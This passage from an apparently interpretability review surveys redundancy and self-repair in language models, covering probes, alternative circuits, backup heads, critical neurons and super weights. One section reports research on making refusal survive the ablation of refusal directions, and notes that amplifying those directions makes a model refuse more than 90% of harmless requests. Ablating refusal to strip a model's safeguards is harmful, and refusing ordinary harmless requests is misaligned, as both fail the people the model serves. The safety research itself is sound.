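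In the medical study, probes also sometimes failed to transfer within one subject. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one set of exam questions scored 0.762 on a second set, close to the 0.785 scored by a probe trained on the second set itself. But a probe trained on questions about research papers scored only 0.555 on the first exam set, compared with 0.859 for a probe trained on that set. The format of the question may matter as much as its subject.

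Poor transfer between domains implies that a model has many groups of hallucination neurons, but it doesn't show that those groups are redundant. If a group that signals errors about law is useless for errors about finance, the law and finance groups can't replace each other. Results within a single domain are better evidence of redundancy. Retraining a probe on the same domain with a different random seed produced a selection of neurons whose Jaccard overlap with the original averaged 0.467. Two lists of equal length with that overlap share about 64% of their neurons, so roughly a third of the list was replaceable.

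The researchers transferred each probe whole, so the comparison between domains also doesn't show whether the relevant neurons differ or only the probe's weights on them do. Keeping the chosen neurons and refitting the weights on the new domain would distinguish the two.

A model with separate groups of neurons for different subjects could still look robust, even if it has no spare copies of them. If an experimenter uses trivia questions to find H-neurons, amplifies them, and then tests the model on legal questions, the model may change very little because the experimenter did not amplify its law-related neurons.

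### Circuits that can replace one another

Circuits show redundancy more directly than probes do, because a researcher can run a circuit and see whether it performs the task. If several different circuits can, the model has more connections capable of performing the task than it needs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a simple copying task in which the model reads five words, a sixth, ten unrelated words, and the first five again, and then has to produce the sixth. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. For each model and condition, they ran the same search three times on fresh examples. The search switches off connections one at a time and restores only those whose loss noticeably changes the output.

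Two searches on the same word-frequency band found circuits that shared 79.5% of their connections in the smallest model but only 38.5% in the largest. Searches on different bands gave nearly the same figures, 76.3% and 36.6%. Most of the variation between circuits therefore came from repeating the search, and word frequency added little.

To test whether the differences mattered, they took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, which suggests that connections found only for rare words, for example, are largely not specialized for them. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. These results suggest a common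 core with interchangeable additions, rather than several complete and independent copies.

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that overlap as little as possible. They mostly used GPT-2 small and a task called indirect object identification. After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for every connection the first circuit used. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name higher every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

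The circuits were less separate than this figure suggests, because they shared 64% of their nodes (the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that the connections join). Damage to a shared head could therefore affect both circuits, even though they use different connections to and from it. The overlap in nodes is probably the more relevant number for predicting the effects of perturbing components.

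Chen and colleagues tried the same method on nine benchmark tasks, and on all of them it produced pairs of accurate circuits that overlapped by 4% to 11%. When they ran the name task 20 times, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Together, these circuits used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit.

The number of circuits that qualify also depends on how strict the test is. In the name task, a circuit passes if it scores one name above another. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with a different method and compared this requirement with a stricter one, that the circuit reproduce the model's whole distribution over next tokens. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections under the easier requirement and 34% under the stricter one. Part of the apparent redundancy thus comes from the looseness of the two-name test. A model may have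 many circuits that rank "Mary" above "John" but far fewer that reproduce all its next-token predictions.

### Whether alternative circuits act as backups

A model with two complete circuits for a task can still fail when it loses one of them. Chen and colleagues tested this on their pair of circuits in GPT-2. When they switched off the connections of the first circuit and left everything else on, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though the second circuit still had 1,193 of its 1,289 connections.

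There are two likely reasons. The 96 shared connections may matter far more than their number suggests, or the rest of the model may push towards the wrong name and overwhelm what remains of the second circuit, which succeeded on its own only when everything else was inactive. The search also included a term that favours circuits whose removal breaks the task, so it was not a neutral test for backups. A circuit that can do the task alone will not necessarily take over in a damaged model.

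In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Chen and colleagues intersected many circuits and arrived at a chain of just three connections, which run from the input to the first feed-forward block, from that block to one attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. The chain alone chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The full model tolerated the removal of any one of the three connections, with accuracy staying at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

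The model had enough redundancy to keep working after losing one connection, but not after losing two. If the connections formed only a chain, cutting one link should disable it as completely as cutting two. The model must therefore have another route that works after the first cut, and the remaining links of the chain must contribute to it. A test that removed connections only one at a time would have missed this limit.

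When the researchers excluded all three connections, their search found no accurate circuits for the whole task. It did find them when the researchers split the task by the order of the names in the sentence. So sparse circuits without these connections can handle each order separately, but apparently no single one can handle both.

In the Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found no working backup for the copying task. Disabling a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and in the other six the model got one answer in 225 right. They disabled connections by substituting values from a prompt without the repeated words, which removed the right information and also gave the rest of the model misleading information. Each circuit also contained the core that the others depend on. Even so, a complete and separate copying circuit should have kept working if one had existed.

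These experiments support degeneracy in the limited sense that different sets of connections can produce the same output. They are much weaker evidence that a model has spare circuits to fall back on.

### Comparisons by model size

Most of this evidence can't show whether larger models have more redundancy. The four models in the medical study are nearly the same size. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which both have 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In the study of transfer between domains, the gap between same-domain and different-domain AUROC showed no trend with model size. It was 0.201 in the smallest model, 0.294 in one with 3.8 billion parameters and 0.160 in the largest.

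Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a frequently cited study in which Méloux and colleagues took small feed-forward networks trained on Boolean functions (simple logical rules such as "A and not B") and enumerated every valid explanation of how each one worked. They found several error-free circuits, several interpretations of each circuit, and a total number of explanations that grew dramatically with network size. These networks were much simpler than a language model.

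The number of valid circuits can also grow without the network becoming better protected. If a researcher adds a neuron that has no effect on the network's output, every valid circuit stays valid with or without that neuron, so the number of valid circuits doubles. Counting only minimal circuits, from which nothing can be removed without making them invalid, would avoid this particular problem.

The Pythia circuits offer the only comparison across several sizes of language model:

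| Model | Possible connections | Average share in a circuit | Overlap between repeated searches | Share of a circuit found in all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 44.6% | 36.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 47.8% | 38.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 38.5% | 27.2% |

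Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the shrinking common core consistent with larger models having more redundant pathways. If a model has more equivalent routes, repeated searches should keep the same ones less often. Tests of the common core alone support this reading, as it retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest.

But other things change along with the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but fewer layers and heads, and its circuits overlap slightly more. Smaller circuits in a larger network also overlap less by chance. Two random sets of connections would share about 18% in the 70M model and 1.4% in the 1.4B model, so relative to chance, the largest model's circuits overlap more than the smallest one's. The smallest model also does poorly at the task, with 30% to 67% accuracy. The researchers say five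 models are too few to separate these influences.

The disabling test bears more directly on the claim about redundancy, and in it the 1.4B model lost the copying ability as completely as the 70M model did.

### Readable information and used information

Probes can also make a signal seem more redundant than it is, because every neuron in a transformer layer reads the same residual stream. Suppose a single attention head adds a vector $e$ to the stream whenever the model lacks a fact it needs. A neuron with gate vector $g$ then receives an extra input of $g \cdot e$, which is at least slightly different from zero for nearly every neuron. A probe could recover the signal from almost any few hundred neurons in the next layer, just as in the medical study, but removing that head would erase the signal from all of them.

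Many neurons can respond to a signal that comes from only a few sources. Vankadaru and colleagues also found that the probe kept most of its performance with only a few random mixtures of the activations. This would be expected if the neurons share a common input, and it is not evidence that each neuron contributes independently to the answer.

Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering the selected neurons had no reliable effect on correctness. Other neurons may have compensated, or the selected ones may have had little influence. Probing cannot distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter has to remove components and measure both the immediate loss and how the rest of the model responds.

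## What happens when components are removed

How much removing a component damages the model's output depends on what the component contributed and how much self-repair compensates for its loss. Several research groups have measured self-repair, mostly by removing attention heads rather than neurons.

### Measuring self-repair

A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output vector adds to the score of a token, which researchers call the token's logit. The total effect of removing the component is the change in that logit when the researcher replaces the component's output and lets every later layer recompute. If no later component responded, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two,

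$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed component's direct effect.

In Rushing and Nanda's example, an attention head adds 0.5 logits to the correct next token. Removing the head takes away that 0.5, but the token's logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$ logits, so the rest of the model has restored 60% of the head's contribution. If the logit had fallen by 0.9 instead, self-repair would be −0.4. They call this downstream breakage because later components do worse without the head.

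The formula gives only the net result. A self-repair of 0.3 could mean that some components restored 0.3, or that some restored 0.5 while others lost 0.2. The formula also suits late components better than early ones. Removing an early component can do great harm even though its direct effect on the logits is close to zero, because it mostly provides input to later layers.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

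Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in GPT-2 small in 2022. They were studying indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John", and had found a few heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these name-mover heads, other heads started copying the name. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

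McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect. It was strongest at the middle layers, where the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

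It is unclear why a model should be able to cope with losing a layer. McGrath and colleagues point out that nobody removes layers during normal use, so the parameters that make this possible would seem to be wasted. They conjecture that training may sometimes break components and so favor networks that can cope, but they have not tested this.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to individual attention heads and ordinary text, and found self-repair in later layers across several model families and sizes.

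### Where the repair comes from

Of the mechanisms involved, backup heads best fit the everyday idea of redundancy, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that they are easy to miss. Earlier work had identified eight of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as backups for the name task. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model barely distinguished these backups from other heads (an AUROC of 0.60). The AUROC rose to 0.94 when the heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main name movers were removed.

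These heads may not be dedicated backups, since Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names in ordinary text as well. When given the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads copied the name even with the name movers still in place. One explanation is that many heads can do the job, and the output of the first one to do it keeps later heads from repeating it. This fits a broader hypothesis called iterative inference, in which each layer reduces whatever error remains in the prediction so far. It can't be true of everything a model does, however. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that nothing seems to compensate for the removal of some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence.

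Self-repair can also happen when later components suppress an answer less. Late components often lower the logit of an answer that earlier components raise. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response to the head's output, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. The difference of $0.7x$ counts as self-repair.

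Rushing and Nanda traced part of this effect to individual feed-forward neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the final-layer neuron that contributed most to the repair restored 10% of one head's direct effect by itself in over 40% of cases. The neurons that contribute most differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

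When self-repair comes from weaker suppression, no other part of the model takes over the removed head's job. A model without any redundancy could therefore show this kind of self-repair, so a high self-repair score is not by itself a measure of redundancy.

Suppression could also reduce the effect of amplification. If the head adds $x$ to the logit and the neuron always subtracts 70% of that, tripling the head's output raises the net gain from $0.3x$ to $0.9x$, an increase of $0.6x$ rather than $2x$. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that self-repair in general works this way, as a fixed counterweight that already operates in the undamaged model, with ablation as one point on a continuous scale of signal strength. In four models from different families, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined responded linearly to the signal's strength, some opposing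 the signal and some reinforcing it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also followed this rule, and all seven were counterweights.

If compensation by other components stays proportional to the change at high strengths, it protects against amplifying a component as well as removing it. But it offsets only a constant fraction of the change, so a strong enough amplification still substantially affects the output.

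The remaining mechanism is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the final rescaling then enlarges everything left in it. If $s$ and $s'$ are the scales by which the model divides the stream before and after the removal, and no other component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

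For example, a head might contribute 0.5 of a token's logit of 15. If removing the head shortens the stream by about 2%, so that $s/s' = 1.02$, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where the head mattered most, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

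However, this repair does not preserve the right answer, because normalisation can't change the sign of the margin. A study that tracks only the right answer's logit therefore overstates the model's robustness to the removal.

### Incomplete and uneven repair

Repair is usually partial. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average response did not fully offset the loss at any layer after the thirteenth. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, for most heads, removal also left a small but noticeable loss.

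Self-repair also varies a great deal between prompts. For the same head in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda found that the model restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than it had lost on others, so that the correct token's logit rose after the removal. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have one simple explanation, a conclusion that Ahmad and colleagues dispute.

How often a damaged model fails depends partly on how much its compensation varies between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have a margin of 0.5 logits, and removing a head takes away 1 logit of direct support. If the model restores 70% of that support on both prompts, each margin falls by 0.3 and both answers stay the same. If it restores 140% on one prompt and nothing on the other, the average is still 70%, but the second answer flips.

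### Repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models repair more of the damage. They used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order, and again had them choose the right name. In each model they identified retrieval heads, which copy the right name from the prompt and raise its logit, and copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to give.

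Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads from each model, starting with the strongest and weakening the last one where necessary, until the model had lost roughly 0.8 logits of direct support for the right name. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have made the comparison unfair, because the ten strongest contribute 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another. The researchers chose the heads on one set of 1,000 prompts and measured the results on 2,000 others.

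The drop in the margin, which they call harm ($H$), then breaks down as

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the deficit, the direct support that the removed heads no longer provide. $R$ is the gain from weaker suppression, and $B$ is the net change in what all other heads and feed-forward layers contribute. $N$ is the effect of the changed final normalisation. Positive values of $R$, $B$ and $N$ reduce the harm, and negative values add to it. The following table splits $B$ into the parts from heads and from feed-forward layers. All columns except the last are in logits.

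| Model | Deficit | Weaker suppression | Other heads | Feed-forward layers | Normalisation | Harm | Harm as share of deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 54% |
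| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 68% |

The three smaller models recovered the whole loss and ended with slightly larger margins than before. The three larger models lost more than half of the deficit. This looks more like a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. However, there is only one trained model of each size, so the step could partly reflect something other than size. The published error margins cover variation between prompts, not between separately trained models.

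The smaller models also differed in how they recovered. In the 410M model, most of the recovery came from weaker suppression. In the 1B and 1.4B models, it came almost entirely from other heads, and in the 1B model a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response.

Gupta and colleagues suggest why weaker suppression helps large models less. They calculated the margin after each layer, as though the model had stopped there. In the four smaller models, the margin rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it peaked at the final layer. Smaller models may overshoot and depend on suppression to correct the excess. In the undamaged 410M model, the suppression heads reduced the margin by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, where the heads could therefore restore only about 0.2 logits if they stopped suppressing entirely.

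Gupta and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it doesn't cover all the results. The 1B and 1.4B models also overshot, but weaker suppression contributed nothing to their recovery from this damage. And the overshoot disappears if one compares the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the rival name.

### Protective backups that restore little

The larger models still had working backups. To test this, Gupta and colleagues selected the heads that made up 90% of the positive response to the damage. They fixed those heads' outputs at their undamaged values at the position where the model gives its answer, and let the later layers run normally. Fixing 34 heads in the 12B model raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, so the response of these heads had added about 0.30 logits to the margin. But the net change across all remaining heads, apart from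 the suppression heads, was only 0.07.

The two figures measure different things, since the net change also includes heads whose support for the right name fell. If the 34 heads added 0.30 and the others lost 0.23, for example, the net change would be 0.07. The 34 heads may also have helped indirectly by affecting later components, an effect that only the blocking test captures. Gupta and colleagues have not established which explanation is correct.

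They then held the suppression heads fixed as well. Harm in the 12B model rose to 1.02 logits, exceeding the 0.85 that the removed heads had contributed. In the 2.8B model it reached 1.77, twice the removed heads' contribution. Losing the retrieval heads evidently made other components less useful too, which the protective responses had masked. The harm from removing a component is limited to its own contribution only if later layers don't respond.

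These results count against the view that more spare components make a model more robust. Gupta and colleagues found 98 retrieval heads in the 410M model and 389 in the 12B model, and the protective group grew from 9 heads to 34. Some increase is unsurprising because larger models have more heads of every kind. But the 12B model recovered much less than the 410M model, the opposite of what one would predict from either count.

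### The effect of 4-bit compression

Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. They rounded only the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit integers. This is a gentler change than removal because the heads still work, though less accurately.

More of the deficit again reached the output in larger models. In the Pythia family, the share rose from 55% at 410 million parameters to 91% at 12 billion, with some ups and downs in between. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on setting heads to zero.

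The comparison is less exact than the one for removal. The researchers aimed for a deficit of 0.5 logits in each model, but the 1.4B and 2.8B Pythia models never reached it, even with 40 and 170 compressed heads. They also switched off half of all eligible heads. When these included many of the important retrieval heads, the average repair shrank as model size increased but stayed positive. Random selections produced no clear trend.

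The evidence from OPT is also weaker for complete removal. As in Pythia, reduced suppression made up for less of the loss as the models grew, but the largest OPT model still showed substantial repair overall.

### What this means for the claim about size

The Pythia results contradict the idea that larger models are generally better at compensating for lost components. They don't show that a larger model always changes more under a given intervention, because Gupta and colleagues made the initial damage equal across model sizes.

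The total change depends on both the initial damage and the share of it that the model restores. Suppose an intervention takes 1 logit from a small model, which restores 60% of it, and 0.3 logits from a large model, which restores 30%. The large model loses less overall (0.21 logits, compared with 0.4) even though it restores a smaller share. Gao and colleagues did not match the initial damage across their models, so the larger ones could have been more stable only because the chosen neurons had less influence.

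The experiments also used different perturbations. Gupta and colleagues weakened or removed attention heads and measured the choice between two names, while Gao and colleagues amplified feed-forward neurons and measured over-compliance. The Pythia experiments do not show how a large model responds when a harmful contribution becomes too strong.

Calling the 12B model "brittle" could overstate the damage. Before the damage, it favored the right name by an average of about 4.3 logits. Losing 0.58 leaves most of that margin, so the model should still choose the right name on most prompts. The initial margins ranged from 3.95 to 5.05 logits across models and, like repair, did not increase with size on this task. If larger models resist some other perturbation better, smaller initial damage is a more likely reason than wider margins or stronger repair, although the explanation could differ between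 tasks.

### Removing several features together

Another way to look for redundancy is to remove components separately and then together, and compare the effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) did this in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells rather than on text. The components were features, which are directions in the residual stream identified by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Kendiukhov grouped the features in threes, with one from each of three layers, and most groups came from a single biological process, such as cell division.

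Kendiukhov removed the features singly, in pairs and all together, in 200 cells each time, and measured the effect $d$ on features near the end of the model. For three features A, B and C, the ratio of joint to separate effects is

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the features make separate contributions that push in the same direction. If all three removals cause exactly the same damage, removing the second and third adds nothing, and the ratio is one third. For two features, the corresponding value is one half. Kendiukhov reports a typical ratio of 0.74 from an earlier study of 20 pairs, and an average of 0.59 for the seven groups of three from a single process. In these groups, removing the third feature had little further effect once the other two were gone.

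The effects must therefore overlap, at least where they are in the same direction. The first two removals had already done part of the damage that the third would have done on its own. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that deepens as more features are involved.

But this overlap doesn't show that the features protect the model by compensating for each other's loss. If A and B were true backups, removing either would do almost nothing, while removing both would do serious damage, so their ratio would be well above 1. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that fit this pattern: the model kept working after any one was removed, but not after any two were. Kendiukhov found a joint effect larger than the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements, which suggests, if anything, that the tested features were not backups for one another.

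Ratios below 1 can also have other causes. If an early feature works by activating a later one, removing the early feature already disables the later one, even though neither is spare. Effects in opposite directions can also lower the ratio. If removing A raises a later feature by 1 and removing B lowers it by 1, the joint effect may be zero, but the formula adds the sizes of the separate effects to get 2. The test covered only eight groups of three, in one model that doesn't process language.

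### Adding redundancy through training

Comparing models of different sizes can't isolate the effect of redundancy, because much else changes with size. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead trained existing models to have more redundancy. They studied refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. Ordinary models have several internal features linked to refusal, but they found that when some of these features fail, the others don't reliably compensate.

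One training method works in rounds. Each round identifies a direction in the residual stream that the model uses to refuse, switches it off along with the directions from all earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model can succeed only by developing another way to refuse. Training on harmless requests at the same time discourages it from refusing everything.

Coalson and Hong then removed neurons linked to refusal from four of the retrained models and from their original versions. For a similar loss of general accuracy, the retrained models refused more reliably than the originals. They conclude that the training made refusal more redundant across neurons as well as directions.

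That conclusion is plausible, but the neuron test doesn't establish it. The retrained models had received extra training in refusing, which could have helped in some other way. Removing the neurons also reduced their general accuracy more than the original models'. Refusal may have come to depend on neurons that the models also need for ordinary tasks. This would make refusal harder to remove without damaging performance on those tasks, even if the models had no spare mechanism for refusing.

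A separate experiment on Llama-3-8B deals with the first problem. Coalson and Hong compared their method with a variant that switched off only the newest direction in each round, so the model could keep relying on the earlier ones. Both versions learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but only the full method made them independent. When the researchers disabled all the learned directions at once, the model trained with the full method still refused almost every harmful request, while the variant lost nearly all its refusals. Both versions had the same size and training examples, so this is much stronger evidence that redundancy itself can protect a behaviour against removal.

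In the same experiment, the researchers also tested a form of amplification by adding the learned directions one at a time while the model answered harmless requests. Three of the directions from the full method each made the model refuse more than 90% of these requests. The independent mechanisms that preserved refusal when others were missing did not prevent this excessive refusal.

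## Small sets of neurons whose loss makes a model collapse

Coalson and Hong had to train extra redundancy into refusal, and ordinary training seems to leave very little redundancy in some more basic functions. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for critical neurons, a very small set whose joint removal destroys a model's general language ability. They found such a set in every model, including one of three neurons in the largest, Qwen2.5-72B.

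### How the search works

Qin and colleagues measure damage by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

where $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Blind guessing from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would give a perplexity of 128,256, and a higher figure means that the model is confidently wrong.

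The search starts with a 30-token passage from Wikipedia. The researchers add random noise to the model's input vectors 100 times and rank all neurons by how much their activations change on average. They then set neurons to zero from the top of the list, adding one at a time, until perplexity on the passage has risen at least tenfold. A smaller set that skips some top-ranked neurons could have the same effect, so the reported "minimum" is an upper limit.

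In one 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers report that the ranking led to the same three neurons for each of 16 passages in five languages. Ranking neurons by activation size or by gradient was less effective at finding the neurons a model depends on. When the researchers used those rankings instead, removing up to 1,000 neurons from each of three models of about 70 billion parameters raised perplexity only modestly.

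### What Qin and colleagues count as a neuron

Qin and colleagues say the 72B model has over 1.1 billion neurons, but they don't explain how they counted them. The figure can't be the number of feed-forward neurons. Their percentages for Llama-3.2-1B imply about 62 million neurons, but that model has only 131,072 feed-forward neurons (16 layers of 8,192). The "three in a billion" figure therefore means little, although three neurons is still very few.

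Most of the critical neurons are in the down projection, the matrix that holds the feed-forward neurons' output vectors. Each one seems to be a channel, meaning one coordinate of what the whole layer adds to the residual stream. If so, setting it to zero would remove everything that the layer's thousands of neurons add to that coordinate.

Qin and colleagues also ran a control experiment that is closer to removing neurons in the usual sense, because it sets their gates or linear inputs to zero. Doing this to the ten highest-ranked units in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, which is serious but far from the collapse they saw in the down projection. Removing 100 units raised it only to 77.6, so the first ten caused nearly all the damage.

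The critical neurons also cluster in the first and last few layers. Qin and colleagues suggest that the middle layers have redundant pathways while the outer layers are bottlenecks, but they do not test this.

### Whether size protects a model

The table gives the size of the critical set for three model families, with perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles before and after removal.

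| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 13.4 | 379,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.6 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 11.2 | 3,340 |
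| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 9.8 | 96,400 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 7.7 | 2,390 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

Larger models do not consistently have to lose more neurons before they collapse. The number rises from four to seven across the Llama models while model size grows seventyfold, but it falls as the Gemma models get larger, and the smallest and largest Qwen models both collapse after losing three. The 72B model's perplexity rose by a factor of about 2,200, which was enough to reduce its answers to stray symbols and its scores on seven benchmarks to zero. The paper's abstract gives this model's increase as up to 20 orders of magnitude, but that figure is for Gemma-7B.

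Small differences in the counts probably mean little, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B needed three removals and Llama-3.3-70B needed seven, even though they have the same architecture. Qwen2.5-32B is an exception. Its perplexity barely passed the tenfold threshold after 45 removals, and 1,000 removals were not enough to raise it a hundredfold. Either this model is more robust or the ranking missed its critical neurons. Size would be a poor explanation for greater robustness, since the 72B model from the same family is not more robust.

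### Redundancy inside the set

Qin and colleagues also removed every combination of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models. The table shows the range of perplexities for each number of neurons removed.

| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
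| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The model still works, though less well, if any one of the four neurons remains. Perplexity exaggerates sudden changes because its definition includes an exponential, but the change is also sudden in the average of $-\log P$, which has no exponential. In the 1B model, losing three of the neurons adds at most 0.33 to this average, and losing the fourth brings the total increase to 11.4.

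The four neurons thus back each other up, but any self-repair elsewhere in the model falls far short of replacing them. The three connections in GPT-2 behaved similarly on the name task, but here all of the model's language ability depends on these four neurons.

Full subset tests exist only for these two small models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, results are reported for one sequence of removals on a question about the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after one removal, 46% after two and 0.0005% after three.

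### Two models of similar size

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a similar search on two 7-billion-parameter models that describe images. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity rose at least tenfold in one step and its descriptions no longer matched the images better than chance. They removed neurons by setting their gates to zero, so these are feed-forward neurons in the ordinary sense.

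Removing the same five neurons made LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse on all ten kinds of object in the test images. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B collapsed only after losing at least 1,200 neurons, and as many as 10,600 for pictures of trains. In the down projection, the figures were four for LLaVA and at least 1,000 for InstructBLIP. Removing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect on both models.

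The two models are nearly the same size, and their apparent difference in robustness, a factor of 240 or more, may be due to how Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by a gradient. The second ranking might place a few critical neurons far down the list, in which case most of the 1,200 removals were unnecessary. Applying both rankings to both models would show whether the difference comes from the models or the rankings.

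The LLaVA results also suggest that the collapse is less sudden than perplexity indicates. As the researchers removed the first four of the five neurons, perplexity stayed nearly flat, but the descriptions got steadily worse and began to contain unintelligible words. Perplexity may have failed to show a similar decline in the subset tests.

### Massive activations and super weights

The most likely explanation for such small critical sets comes from research on extreme values inside transformers. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations, enormous values in a few channels of the residual stream at a few token positions. Mengxia Yu and colleagues then reported super weights, single trained weights in the down projection whose removal badly damages a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the removal in five models, with catastrophic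 results in each. Removing the largest weights instead had no effect in two models, so a large weight is not necessarily critical.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) finds that one or two early feed-forward blocks produce these values, nearly always at the first token, whatever that token is. The values stay in the residual stream through the middle layers, until a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

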